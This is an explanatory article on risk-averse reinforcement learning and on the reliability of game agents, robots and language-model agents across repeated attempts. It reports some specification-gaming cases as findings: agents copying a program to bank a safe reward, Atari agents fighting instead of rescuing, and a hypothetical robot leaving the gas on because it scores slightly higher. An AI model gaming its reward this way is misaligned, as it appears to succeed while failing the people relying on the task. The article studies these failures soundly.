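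Those 900 include the most successful episodes. Suppose a robot early in training walks the full course in 5% of episodes and soon falls in the rest. Ordinary training makes the actions in the successful walks more likely. Training on the 10% CVaR gives those walks no weight, because the worst tenth consists entirely of falls. The robot may learn to fall slightly later while ignoring a strategy it has already found.

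The gradient can also vanish. Policy A burns the eggs 15% of the time, so its worst tenth of episodes all score 0. Reducing the failure rate to 12% would improve the policy but leave the 10% CVaR at 0, so the algorithm would get no signal favoring the change. Luo identifies both causes of slow learning, the unused episodes and the flat lower tail. The proposed remedy combines a risk-neutral policy, which can learn from every episode, with an adjustable policy for the states that require caution. The method assumes that these states are a small part of the task.

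#### Agents that stood still or entered the lava

Godbout and colleagues tested CVaR training on a small grid where the shortest route to the goal ran beside lava. The agent lost 0.035 points per step, gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for entering the lava. Episodes lasted at most 40 steps, and in the main experiment 10% of actions were random. The best route moved further from the lava as the CVaR level fell from 100% to 4% and then to 1%.

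Most agents learned to go round the lava. Some walked to a wall and stayed there until time ran out, which gave a return of −1.4. Others walked straight into the lava, which took two steps and gave a return of −1.07. Reaching the goal within the time limit gave a return of at least −0.4.

If the agent doesn't know how to reach the goal, entering the lava is therefore better than standing still under both CVaR and the mean. Godbout and colleagues classify standing still as a failure to converge and count how many of ten runs ended that way. Their counts exclude the agents that entered the lava.

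| Algorithm and training length | Risk-neutral | CVaR at 4% | CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IQN-CVaR, 5 million steps | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| IQN-CVaR, 10 million steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

IQN-CVaR chooses actions using the lower quantiles of the returns that a distributional critic predicts. At the 1% level it failed in eight of ten runs, compared with four for its risk-neutral version, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. Doubling the training reduced the failures to three. Risk-neutral agents failed too, and Godbout and colleagues mainly suspect poor exploration, because the agent observed only its own position and had to find the goal by accident. An agent that seldom reaches the goal gets little evidence that anything is better than waiting or ending the episode.

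ACReL was more dependable here, but its theoretical guarantee does not explain why. The proof that training converges assumes convex rewards and transitions, an assumption that Godbout and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive.

### A spacecraft that can fail its inspections

Abdin's study shows what a risk-averse objective can achieve when training goes well. A simulated spacecraft has 25 days to inspect satellites in low Earth orbit. It starts at one of five satellites and chooses which of the others to visit, usually without time to visit them all. An ordinary inspection earns between 1 and 4 points, depending on the satellite. Up to two satellites at a time are in a high-risk state, for instance because they are tumbling. Inspecting one of these successfully earns a bonus of 2.5 points, but the inspection has a 15% chance of failing, which loses 8 points.

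For a satellite worth 2.5 points, the risky inspection earns $0.85 \times 5 - 0.15 \times 8 = 3.05$ points on average, so a risk-neutral planner should prefer it to a safe inspection of a satellite with the same value. But its variance is 21.5, so if we consider this inspection alone, it is the worse choice under the mean-variance objective at any variance weight above about 0.026.

Abdin trained three planners at each of three weights and tested all nine on the same 4,000 missions. A mission counts as a loss if its total return is negative.

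| Planner | Mean return | Variance | 10th percentile | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |
| Risk-neutral | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| Weight 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| Weight 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

With a weight of 0.3, the chance of a loss fell by about 40%, but the mean return also fell by about a quarter, to slightly below that of choosing satellites at random. The worst return in 12,000 test missions improved from −22.6 to −14.8. Under the scoring rule, a return of −22.6 requires three failed inspections, while −14.8 requires two.

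Losses remained partly because the rules required the spacecraft to make another inspection whenever enough time remained, even if every satellite within reach was risky. An operator who could end the mission early might reduce the losses further.

The problem is small enough to solve exactly for the best trade-off between mean and variance by checking every order of visits. At the same variance, the learned planners earned 94% to 96% of the highest possible mean. But the exact solutions were more likely to end in a loss, with a chance of 11.6% at a variance of about 20, compared with 7.5% for the learned planner. At a variance of about 28, the exact solution's chance of a loss was 14.2%, higher than the risk-neutral planner's 12.9%.

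The two methods measure variance differently. The exact calculation pools all missions, so its variance includes the difference between missions with many valuable satellites and missions with few. A planner can reduce this variance by earning less on the good missions, without preventing any failures. The learned planner penalises the variance it predicts from the current state, which comes mostly from risky inspections. An engineer who judged the planners only by the mean-variance formula would have picked the ones with more losses.

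### Safe on average but not in the worst episodes

Engineers often score safety separately from performance. They give the agent a *cost* for each violation, such as entering a hazard, and set a budget for the average cost per episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studied whether policies that meet such a budget also meet it in their worst episodes, which are those in the upper tail of the cost distribution.

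A common training method adds a multiplier $\kappa$ to the objective:

$$J_R(\pi) - \kappa\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_R$ is the mean return, $J_C$ is the mean cost and $d$ is the budget. Training raises $\kappa$ while the mean cost is above the budget. Suppose the budget is 25, and a policy costs nothing in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest. Its mean cost is 10, so the method has no reason to correct it, although its worst tenth averages four times the budget.

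Tetteh and Fleming used a cost budget of 25 in simulated tasks of up to 1,000 steps. In the navigation tasks, a robot works among hazards whose layout changes every episode. In the locomotion tasks, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it exceeds a speed limit. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs. They tested existing algorithms and their own, OQ-SAC, which penalises each action according to the highest quarter of its predicted costs. The results below are averages over three training runs.

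| Task and algorithm | Mean return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (navigation), CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal1 (navigation), TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointPush1 (navigation), OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| PointPush1 (navigation), SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion), SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion), OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

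The policies trained with CPO on PointGoal1 and with both algorithms on PointPush1 met the cost budget on average, but in their worst episodes their cost was several times the budget. They also earned very little reward. Most of the other navigation policies exceeded the budget even on average, so their mean cost would have been enough to reject them.

#### When stricter training helped

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of training on two navigation tasks, in 38 runs. In one, the agent could see how much of its budget remained. Another predicted a distribution of costs for every action. As the penalties increased, the agents gave up the task and the return fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed far above the budget and often rose.

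On the locomotion tasks, OQ-SAC's worst episodes stayed within the budget in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. Its return on HalfCheetah was close to the average for SAC-Lagrangian, whose results varied greatly between runs. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean predicted cost instead of the tail also stayed within the budget on HalfCheetah and Hopper, so meeting the budget in the worst episodes of those two tasks did not require an objective aimed at them.

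The suggested explanation is that a policy needs a way to be both safe and successful in most episodes. A running robot can stay under a speed limit and still cover a lot of ground. In 200 test episodes, an OQ-SAC policy on HalfCheetah stayed within the budget every time, with a median return of 2,931. On the PointButton1 navigation task, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those had high returns. On PointGoal2, safe episodes had returns near zero. In navigation tasks, hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so a stronger penalty on hazards also discourages the robot from doing the task.

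A policy can stay within the budget in most episodes and still exceed it in the tail if the remaining episodes are severe. In a variant of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94% of episodes were within the budget, but the worst tenth averaged 116. The same experiment varied the number of hazards from one to sixteen, and no policy met the budget in its tail. It used one training run per setting, so it does not establish how the number of hazards affects safety. Tetteh and Fleming also warn that every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the results.

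### When a safer tail costs average return

CVaR training can raise a policy's mean return only if that mean was below the highest possible. Policies often fall short of this maximum in practice, because training is imperfect and failures lower the mean.

Fukazawa and colleagues trained simulated robots from fixed sets of recorded experience, with random penalties for running too fast or leaning too far. Their objective combines the CVaR of the predicted return with a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. On one Walker2d dataset, the settings that put more weight on the worst returns improved both the CVaR and the mean. The researchers suggest that disastrous episodes were frequent enough that avoiding them raised the mean. On a similar HalfCheetah dataset, the CVaR changed but the mean hardly did.

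The Walker2d result is not robust, however. In a separate comparison on the same dataset, adding the CVaR term to imitation alone raised the 10% CVaR from −96 to 128 but lowered the mean from 617 to 586. In longer tests at a fixed point in training, the method averaged 384, with a CVaR of −310, while a risk-neutral method averaged 647, with a CVaR of −30. The uncertainties were too large to show that either method was better, but the tests do not support a general claim that suppressing failures raises the mean.

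The imitation term was essential, because without it the mean on Walker2d was −14 and 63% of the policy's actions were unlike those in the data. A critic cannot reliably predict the tail of the return distribution for an unfamiliar action. Fukazawa and colleagues also prove that if two policies differ in a fraction $\delta$ of their action probabilities, the CVaR of a bounded score at level $\alpha$ can differ by up to $\delta/\alpha$ of the score's range. Moving 1% of the probability to unfamiliar actions can therefore change the 10% CVaR by up to a tenth of the range, ten times the largest possible change in the mean. Rigter and colleagues address the same danger by training several models of the environment and treating disagreement between them as another source of risk.

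Whether avoiding a risky action raises or lowers the mean return depends on whether its failure rate is above or below break-even, the rate at which the risky and safe actions have the same mean. In Abdin's example, a successful risky inspection earns 5 points, a failed one loses 8 and a safe one earns 2.5, so the break-even rate is $2.5/13$, or 19%. The actual rate was 15%, so avoiding risky inspections had to lower the mean, unless it saved enough time for other inspections. At a rate of 25%, avoiding them would have raised the mean. The failure rate in Fukazawa and colleagues' simplest test was also below break-even. One group of actions earned about 9 points but had a 5% chance of a 40-point penalty, for a mean of 7, while a safe group averaged 5. Their algorithm chose the safe group and gave up 2 points on average, which is the intended effect of a risk-averse objective.

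A safer policy can have the same mean return as a risky one but milder failures, as with the two breakfast-cooking robots. It can even have a higher mean if the risky policy fails more often than the break-even rate, or if the original training missed a better policy. But safety must lower the mean when the risky policy has the highest attainable mean and no safer policy matches it. An engineer can look for a safer alternative by plotting the return and cost of each test episode. If many episodes are both safe and successful, further training may make them more common with little loss of return. If almost none are, as on Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, a stricter penalty may lower the return without making the worst episodes safe.

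## From stable returns to reliability in use

Even when risk-averse training works, all it delivers is a policy with a good record of returns in testing. To conclude from that record that the agent will be reliable in use, an engineer needs four further premises:

- The test included enough episodes to reveal the failures that matter.
- The conditions in use resemble those in the test.
- The return records everything the user cares about.
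- The agent stays unchanged after the test.

The engineer can use the rule of three to check whether the test was long enough. The engineer can also freeze the policy, since one more training step can make a walking robot fall. Neither precaution helps if the conditions change or if the return omits some kind of harm. In either case, an agent could complete a million test episodes without a bad return and still fail in use.

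### Failures on easier versions of a game

A return distribution describes a policy under particular conditions. If $d(c)$ is the probability of meeting condition $c$, the chance of a return below some level $x$ is

$$\Pr(R < x) = \sum_c d(c)\,\Pr(R < x \mid c).$$

Statistics calculated from test returns don't measure how a policy performs under conditions the test never included. The figures from Flageat and colleagues, for example, describe only how policies perform under noise that was present in training.

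In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on slightly altered versions of the Atari games they had learned. Their software, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. It offers more than 224 variations of more than 33 games, and most of them should be no harder for a person than the original. After the agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, the researchers froze the policies and ran them for 30 episodes on each original and each variation.

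| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player's boxer coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Pong, opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
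| Breakout, all blocks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

Each figure is an interquartile mean. PPO's 99 in Boxing is one point below the highest possible score, a knockout, so the middle half of its scores must have been almost identical. PPO scored this high even though each episode began after a random delay and, a quarter of the time, the game repeated the previous action instead of the one the policy had just picked. But a change of colour lowered its score to −1, about level with its opponent.

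In the original game of Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle moves up and down with the ball, so a policy can return the ball by tracking either the ball or the opponent. Both methods produce the same distribution of returns, so no measure of spread or of the lower tail can distinguish them in that game. Once the opponent stands still, only a policy that tracks the ball keeps working.

To check that the variations were not simply harder, the researchers recruited about 130 people. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 more, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. Human scores were higher on the variations in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15, after adjusting for the score of random play. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because people always played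 the variation last and could learn as they went, while the agents' policies were frozen. Still, it establishes that the variations were not too difficult.

The paper describes the failures as systematic, but its results include exceptions. IMPALA did slightly better in Freeway with the cars stopped, and recolouring the blocks in Breakout did not hurt PPO's performance. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw image. Changes of colour hardly affected those agents, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores sharply. Making a policy robust to one kind of change may therefore not make it robust to another. Lee and Yoon found that walking robots can be just as sensitive to a heavier torso.

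*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing language-model agents, which are language models that act through software tools, under three kinds of change. The evaluator makes a tool time out or return an error, alters details such as date formats and the order of data fields, or rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. The score for each kind of change is the success rate under that change divided by the original success rate, capped at 1.

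That ratio compares totals, so it can stay high even when the agent fails tasks it used to complete. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks, and after a rewording it completes only the other 50. Its robustness score is a perfect 1, although it now fails every task it used to complete. Comparing results task by task would reveal this without extra runs, because the evaluator has already run every task under both conditions.

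### Harm that the return leaves out

The game Kangaroo illustrates a second gap between returns and reliability. The player is a mother kangaroo whose goal is to reach her joey, and she earns points for doing so, as well as for punching monkeys and collecting fruit. PPO scored 13,525 in the original game but 0 when Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and other dangers, leaving a safe path to the joey. They note that agents in this game put fighting ahead of the rescue. The high original score was therefore a poor measure of whether the agent could rescue the joey.

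Harm that the reward doesn't measure is more serious than an unfinished rescue. Suppose policy B, the steady breakfast cook, leaves the gas on after one breakfast in ten, and the reward depends only on the food. Its returns still lie between 75 and 95, and its 10% CVaR is still 76. A test of 10,000 breakfasts would confirm both figures precisely, even though the policy would leave the gas on about 1,000 times.

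Training may also favour harmful behaviour. If the delay from turning off the gas lowers the return by a tenth of a point, a policy that skips this step scores a tenth of a point more at every breakfast. It has a higher mean, a higher CVaR at every level and the same spread, so risk-neutral and risk-averse training would both select it. The engineer could add a separate constraint on leaving the gas on, but only after thinking of that hazard, and a constraint on the average across episodes can still permit very bad ones.

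#### Break-ins that end before the reward arrives

The break-ins that Bates and colleagues counted in simulated computer networks are a harm of this kind, because a break-in that ends within a step doesn't affect the reward. In one version of their simulator, the attacker moves first, attacks in 90% of steps, always succeeds, and can enter through only one machine. A defender that restores that machine every time will end each step with a clean network. If the reward is +1 for a clean network, the defender should earn exactly 100 in every 100-step episode, even though the attacker has controlled a machine in about 90 of the steps.

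In another version, the defender moves first and can set up decoys, and the best agents prevent every break-in. They too should earn exactly 100 in every episode. The two return distributions are identical, with no spread and no lower tail, even though the earlier version has about 90 break-ins per episode and this one has none. That difference matters because a real attacker may need only a moment inside to copy a file.

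Bates and colleagues used their count of compromised machines to compare five reward functions. Two of the dense rewards subtract a point for each compromised machine, and the more complex of these also penalizes the defender's actions. The sparse rewards depend only on whether the network is in its best or worst state. The table gives the average number of compromised machines and the average over the worst 5% of test episodes. The first simulator, Yawning Titan, models a simple chain of machines, and the second, MiniCAGE, models an office network with 13 hosts.

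| Reward | Yawning Titan, mean | Worst 5% | MiniCAGE, mean | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for the best state | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| +1 for the best, −1 for the worst | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| −1 for the worst state | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense, per machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

On the simple network, the rewards with a +1 for the best state were better in both columns. Penalizing only the worst state worked badly, partly because a defender reaches that state less often as it improves, so it has less to learn from. On MiniCAGE, the sparse +1 reward had the lowest mean, but its worst episodes were about 50% worse than those of the complex dense reward. The paper's general claim that sparse rewards give lower-risk policies therefore doesn't hold on its more realistic network.

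The evidence on the reliability of training is also mixed. On Yawning Titan, performance fluctuated far less during training with the sparse rewards. On MiniCAGE, the fluctuation was again lower, but the measure of spread across training runs was higher for the +1 reward (0.46) than for the complex dense one (0.31). That measure is hard to interpret because Bates and colleagues subtract the mean from each run's result and divide by $\sigma$ before taking the interquartile range. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those runs, dividing by it removes the overall size of the differences between them, so the measure reflects only the shape of their distribution.

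Counting compromised machines also treats all machines alike. On MiniCAGE, agents trained with the +1 reward mostly confined the attacker to ordinary users' machines, and the attacker gained high-level access to enterprise hosts 1.31 times per episode instead of 21.80. But the attacker also disrupted the operational server, its final target, 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the complex dense reward. An operator who cares mainly about that server would choose the agent trained with the dense reward, even though it lets the attacker compromise more machines.

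The count also requires knowing which machines an attacker has controlled. Nobody can be sure of this in a real network, so an engineer can use the count to choose an agent in a simulator but not to monitor it after deployment.

#### Consistent behaviour

An evaluator can look at the behaviour directly if the return may omit something important. Flageat and colleagues define *behavioural reproducibility* as how similarly a policy behaves from one episode to the next, regardless of its return. In their example, the breakfast robot takes the same path every morning to gather its ingredients, so the people in the kitchen learn to stay out of its way. A robot that changes its path at random may cook equally good breakfasts but is more likely to bump into someone.

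The evaluator first reduces each episode to a short description, such as the fraction of time that each foot of a walking robot touches the ground. The evaluator then calculates the distance between the descriptions of every pair of episodes. The measure, $\mathrm{MAD}_B$, is the median absolute deviation of this set of distances, $D$.

R-ES, the variant of evolution strategies trained for steady returns, also behaved consistently by this measure on the Ant task, although its training rewarded only returns. Ordinary evolution strategies did less well on other tasks.

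However, the measure is flawed because it depends on how much the distances vary, not on how large they are. Suppose the breakfast robot picks at random among three paths, all equally different from one another. About two thirds of the pairs of episodes are then the same distance apart, so that distance is the median. More than half of the deviations from the median are therefore zero, and $\mathrm{MAD}_B$ is 0. A robot that always took one path would also score 0. The median of $D$ would distinguish these robots, and the mean of $D$ would also reflect a path that the robot took on only a few mornings.

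Consistency helps people who have to work around a machine, but a consistent machine can still be harmful. For example, a robot might leave the gas on every morning.

### Any of several attempts, or all of them

If a user can try a task several times, the value of variation between episodes depends on what happens to the failed attempts. In the discussion so far, such variation has looked like a defect or at best a matter of preference.

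Consider two agents that each succeed in 80% of attempts. The first, an erratic agent, succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task. The second, a selective agent, always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest. If $p_i$ is the probability of success on task $i$ and there are $m$ tasks, then with $k$ independent attempts at each task,

$$\text{all } k \text{ succeed: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i^k, \qquad \text{at least one succeeds: } 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)^k.$$

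Researchers write the first quantity as pass^k and the second as pass@k.

| Attempts per task | Erratic, all succeed | Erratic, at least one | Selective, all succeed | Selective, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 99% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 17% | 99.9997% | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 1.2% | almost 100% | 80% | 80% |

Both agents produce the same histogram when all attempts are pooled, with a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. All of that variance is between attempts at the same task for the erratic agent, and between tasks for the selective agent. As with the two imaginary laboratories, pooling hides this difference, so the evaluator has to repeat each task to see it.

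Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with the average of $(2\hat p_i - 1)^2$, where $\hat p_i$ is the observed success rate on task $i$. With enough runs, this *outcome consistency* is 0.36 for the erratic agent and 1 for the selective one. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Having few runs also inflates the score on average. With five runs per task, the erratic agent's expected score is 0.49.

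The erratic agent is the better choice if the user can recognise failures and discard them without loss. A programmer with a complete set of tests can run it until a program passes, which takes 1.25 attempts on average. The selective agent would fail on a fifth of the programs however often it ran. But if eight customers each make one request of the same kind, the business cannot discard failures. The erratic agent will fail at least one customer 83% of the time. The selective agent will serve either all of them or none, so the business can use a single trial to find out whether to pass those requests to its staff.

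Most real cases lie in between, because failures do some damage. If a success is worth $G$ and a failure does damage $L$, retrying the erratic agent is worthwhile when $0.8\,G > 0.2\,L$, that is, when the damage is less than four times the gain. Retrying the selective agent after a failure is never worthwhile, because it will fail again.

Checks for failure are rarely perfect either. Suppose the user's check accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first accepted answer from up to eight attempts. With the erratic agent, the user then accepts a wrong answer on 2.4% of tasks. With the selective agent, the user accepts a wrong answer on 57% of the tasks that agent cannot do, which is 11% of all tasks. Retries therefore need a better check when some tasks are beyond the agent, and the user may not know which tasks those are.

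### Language-model agents on repeated runs

Developers now train many language-model agents partly by reinforcement learning. An episode is one attempt at a task, and the return is often 1 for success or 0 for failure. Several studies from 2026 repeat each task to see whether an agent is closer to the erratic or the selective extreme.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks. The tasks come from online retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up records and changes them. It succeeds only if the database ends in the right state, with no missing or extra changes. For 30 of the tasks, it must also write a satisfactory final message.

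Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, succeeding in 66.5% of attempts. It succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks, and in about 36% of attempts on the rest. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of them, so Opus 5 is much more like the selective agent than its average alone suggests.

Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, was closer to the erratic extreme. It succeeded in 51.7% of attempts, but solved only 10.9% of tasks in all 20 attempts and 89.4% at least once. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes and never solves. For Qwen3.8-27B, the shares are 11%, 78% and 11%. Kimi-K3 had a higher average success rate, 57.4%, and always solved 17.6% of the tasks.

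Even the tasks in the "always" group carry some risk, because 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

The 89.4% would be useful only to a user who could identify the successful attempt and undo the others, and both are difficult in this setting. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the records, so the agent's messages and tool calls contained no sign of failure. Their software restores the database before each attempt, but a company that had refunded the wrong customer could not simply start again.

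Consistency also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of data-analysis tasks and counted an attempt as successful only if every decision in it was correct. On 48 "go" tasks, where the right course was to proceed, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% and every time on 31%. It never succeeded on the 18 "divert" tasks, so the gap between the two measures was zero. A small gap is therefore a good sign only when the success rate is high. GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent on "go" tasks.

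#### Estimating a run of successes

The chance that every attempt succeeds is hard to estimate from a short test. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the standard estimate of pass^k is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the fraction of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) applies it to eight successes in ten runs and gets 2.2% for eight in a row, which it describes as the chance that eight successive users all have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 17% chance of that.

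The formula is right on average over many tests, but its estimate from a single ten-run test is very erratic. The estimate is 0 for seven successes or fewer, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten, so one lucky run can multiply it by nine. An evaluator can reduce this variation by averaging over many tasks or by making $n$ much larger than $k$.

Raising the success rate to the power $k$ is less erratic, but it is valid only if the runs are independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that runs are often linked. For instance, an outage in a shared tool could make all eight attempts fail. Raising an average success rate to the power $k$ also gives the wrong result when the tasks differ in difficulty, as the example of the selective agent shows.

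#### Longer tasks and higher standards

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses reliability in terms of task length, meaning the time a skilled person would need to do the task. Its main measure is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. It also reports the shorter length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

A simple model shows why the gap can be large. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, and completes ten-hour tasks half the time. Its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is then $0.5^{t/10}$, which is 80% at about 3.2 hours. A user who needs 99% reliability would have to restrict the agent to tasks of about 9 minutes or less, even though its headline figure is ten hours.

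A user cannot tell from either length whether the failures are erratic or selective. At the 80% length, an agent may fail one attempt in five at every task, or every attempt at one task in five.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and concluded that reliability improved much less than average success over 24 months of releases. Their overall score combines consistency, robustness to changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. The last matters for retries because an agent that could identify its own failures would provide the check that the user lacks.

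They leave safety out of the overall score because averaging it with the rest could hide rare disasters. But their separate safety score is also an average, calculated as 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the violations. An agent that causes the most severe harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does an agent that causes minor harm, with a severity of 0.25, in 4%. A user who wants to know about the worst outcomes needs the two factors separately, or a count of severe violations.

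### Training for rare successes

Training an agent for variation across attempts can make sense if retrying is easy and failures are easy to recognise. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a gap between an agent's success rate in one attempt and its rate of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts shows that it can already find some solutions but doesn't find them consistently. Training might make those solutions more common. But the gap describes only the current policy, so it doesn't predict or limit what training can achieve.

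Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, go further and train for the upper tail. Their method, TailRL, suits rewards between 0 and 1. For each threshold $\tau$ in that range, it considers the probability that an attempt earns more than $\tau$, and it maximises the average logarithm of those probabilities:

$$J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \ln \Pr(r > \tau)\, d\tau.$$

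Without the logarithm, the integral would be the mean reward. With it, a small increase in a rare event's probability counts for more than the same increase in a common one. Going from 1% to 2% adds as much as going from 50% to 100%. The gradient also equals a weighted sum of the gradients for the expected best of one attempt, of two, of three and so on, with weights $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$

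The algorithm samples a group of attempts at each task. At every reward threshold, it divides one unit of credit equally among the attempts whose rewards exceed it. If four attempts earn rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the algorithm splits the credit among three of them for thresholds below 0.5 and gives it all to the best attempt for thresholds above that. The resulting weights are 0, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67, so the best attempt gets four times the weight of each middle attempt for twice the reward.

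TailRL does nearly the reverse of training on CVaR, which learns only from the worst episodes. The two breakfast-cooking policies have the same mean return, but if each cooks two breakfasts, the better one averages 97.75 for policy A and 88.3 for policy B. TailRL would therefore favour A, which burns the eggs 15% of the time. That would suit a restaurant that cooked every order twice and served the better plate, but not a household that eats whatever the robot makes.

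When rewards are 0 or 1, the objective is the logarithm of the success probability. The erratic agent scores $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$ on every task. The selective agent scores 0 on most tasks and minus infinity on the rest, so the objective strongly favours the erratic agent.

#### Copying the program or improving it

In the clearest experiment, a small language model was trained to make C++ programs run faster. The reward was 0 if the rewritten program failed any test and otherwise equaled its speed-up, so an exact copy of the original received a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's attempts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

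Policies trained with GRPO and RLOO, two common methods that optimize mean reward, soon learned to copy the input program. More than 98% of their programs were correct, and their mean reward settled just below 1. These policies are stable by the definitions used for walking robots, because their rewards have little spread and almost no lower tail. But they are useless, since the user already has the original program and even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster.

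TailRL's programs failed more often, but their mean reward was 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast on average. TailRL therefore also did better on mean reward, which the other two methods were supposed to maximise, so copying was not the policy with the highest mean. Copying was just easy for training to settle on, much like standing still in the lava grid. If a rewrite fails with probability $q$, it has to run $1/(1-q)$ times as fast when it works to match the reward for copying on average. At a failure rate of 74%, that is nearly four times as fast, which a policy seldom achieves early in training.

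A second experiment, on mazes, supports this explanation. When the initial policy found a shortest path reasonably often, GRPO, RLOO and TailRL all learned well. As the initial success rate fell towards 0.01%, only TailRL still learned reliably. Its advantage was largest when good attempts were possible but rare.

In the programming task, failures are easy to discard because the test suite rejects programs that give wrong answers. But the tests have to be thorough, because with 1,024 attempts, even a rare kind of faulty program that passes them has many chances to appear, and the user will pick it if it is the fastest.

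In another experiment, a model had to click on the part of a computer screen that matched an instruction. TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with a single click. With several clicks, TailRL did far better, and the larger of two models needed 4 attempts with TailRL to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024. But the evaluators knew where the target was and counted a success if any click landed on it. A person who asks an agent to click a button has no such check, and a wrong click may already have sent the message or deleted the file. That person depends on the first click, where the two methods are about equally reliable.
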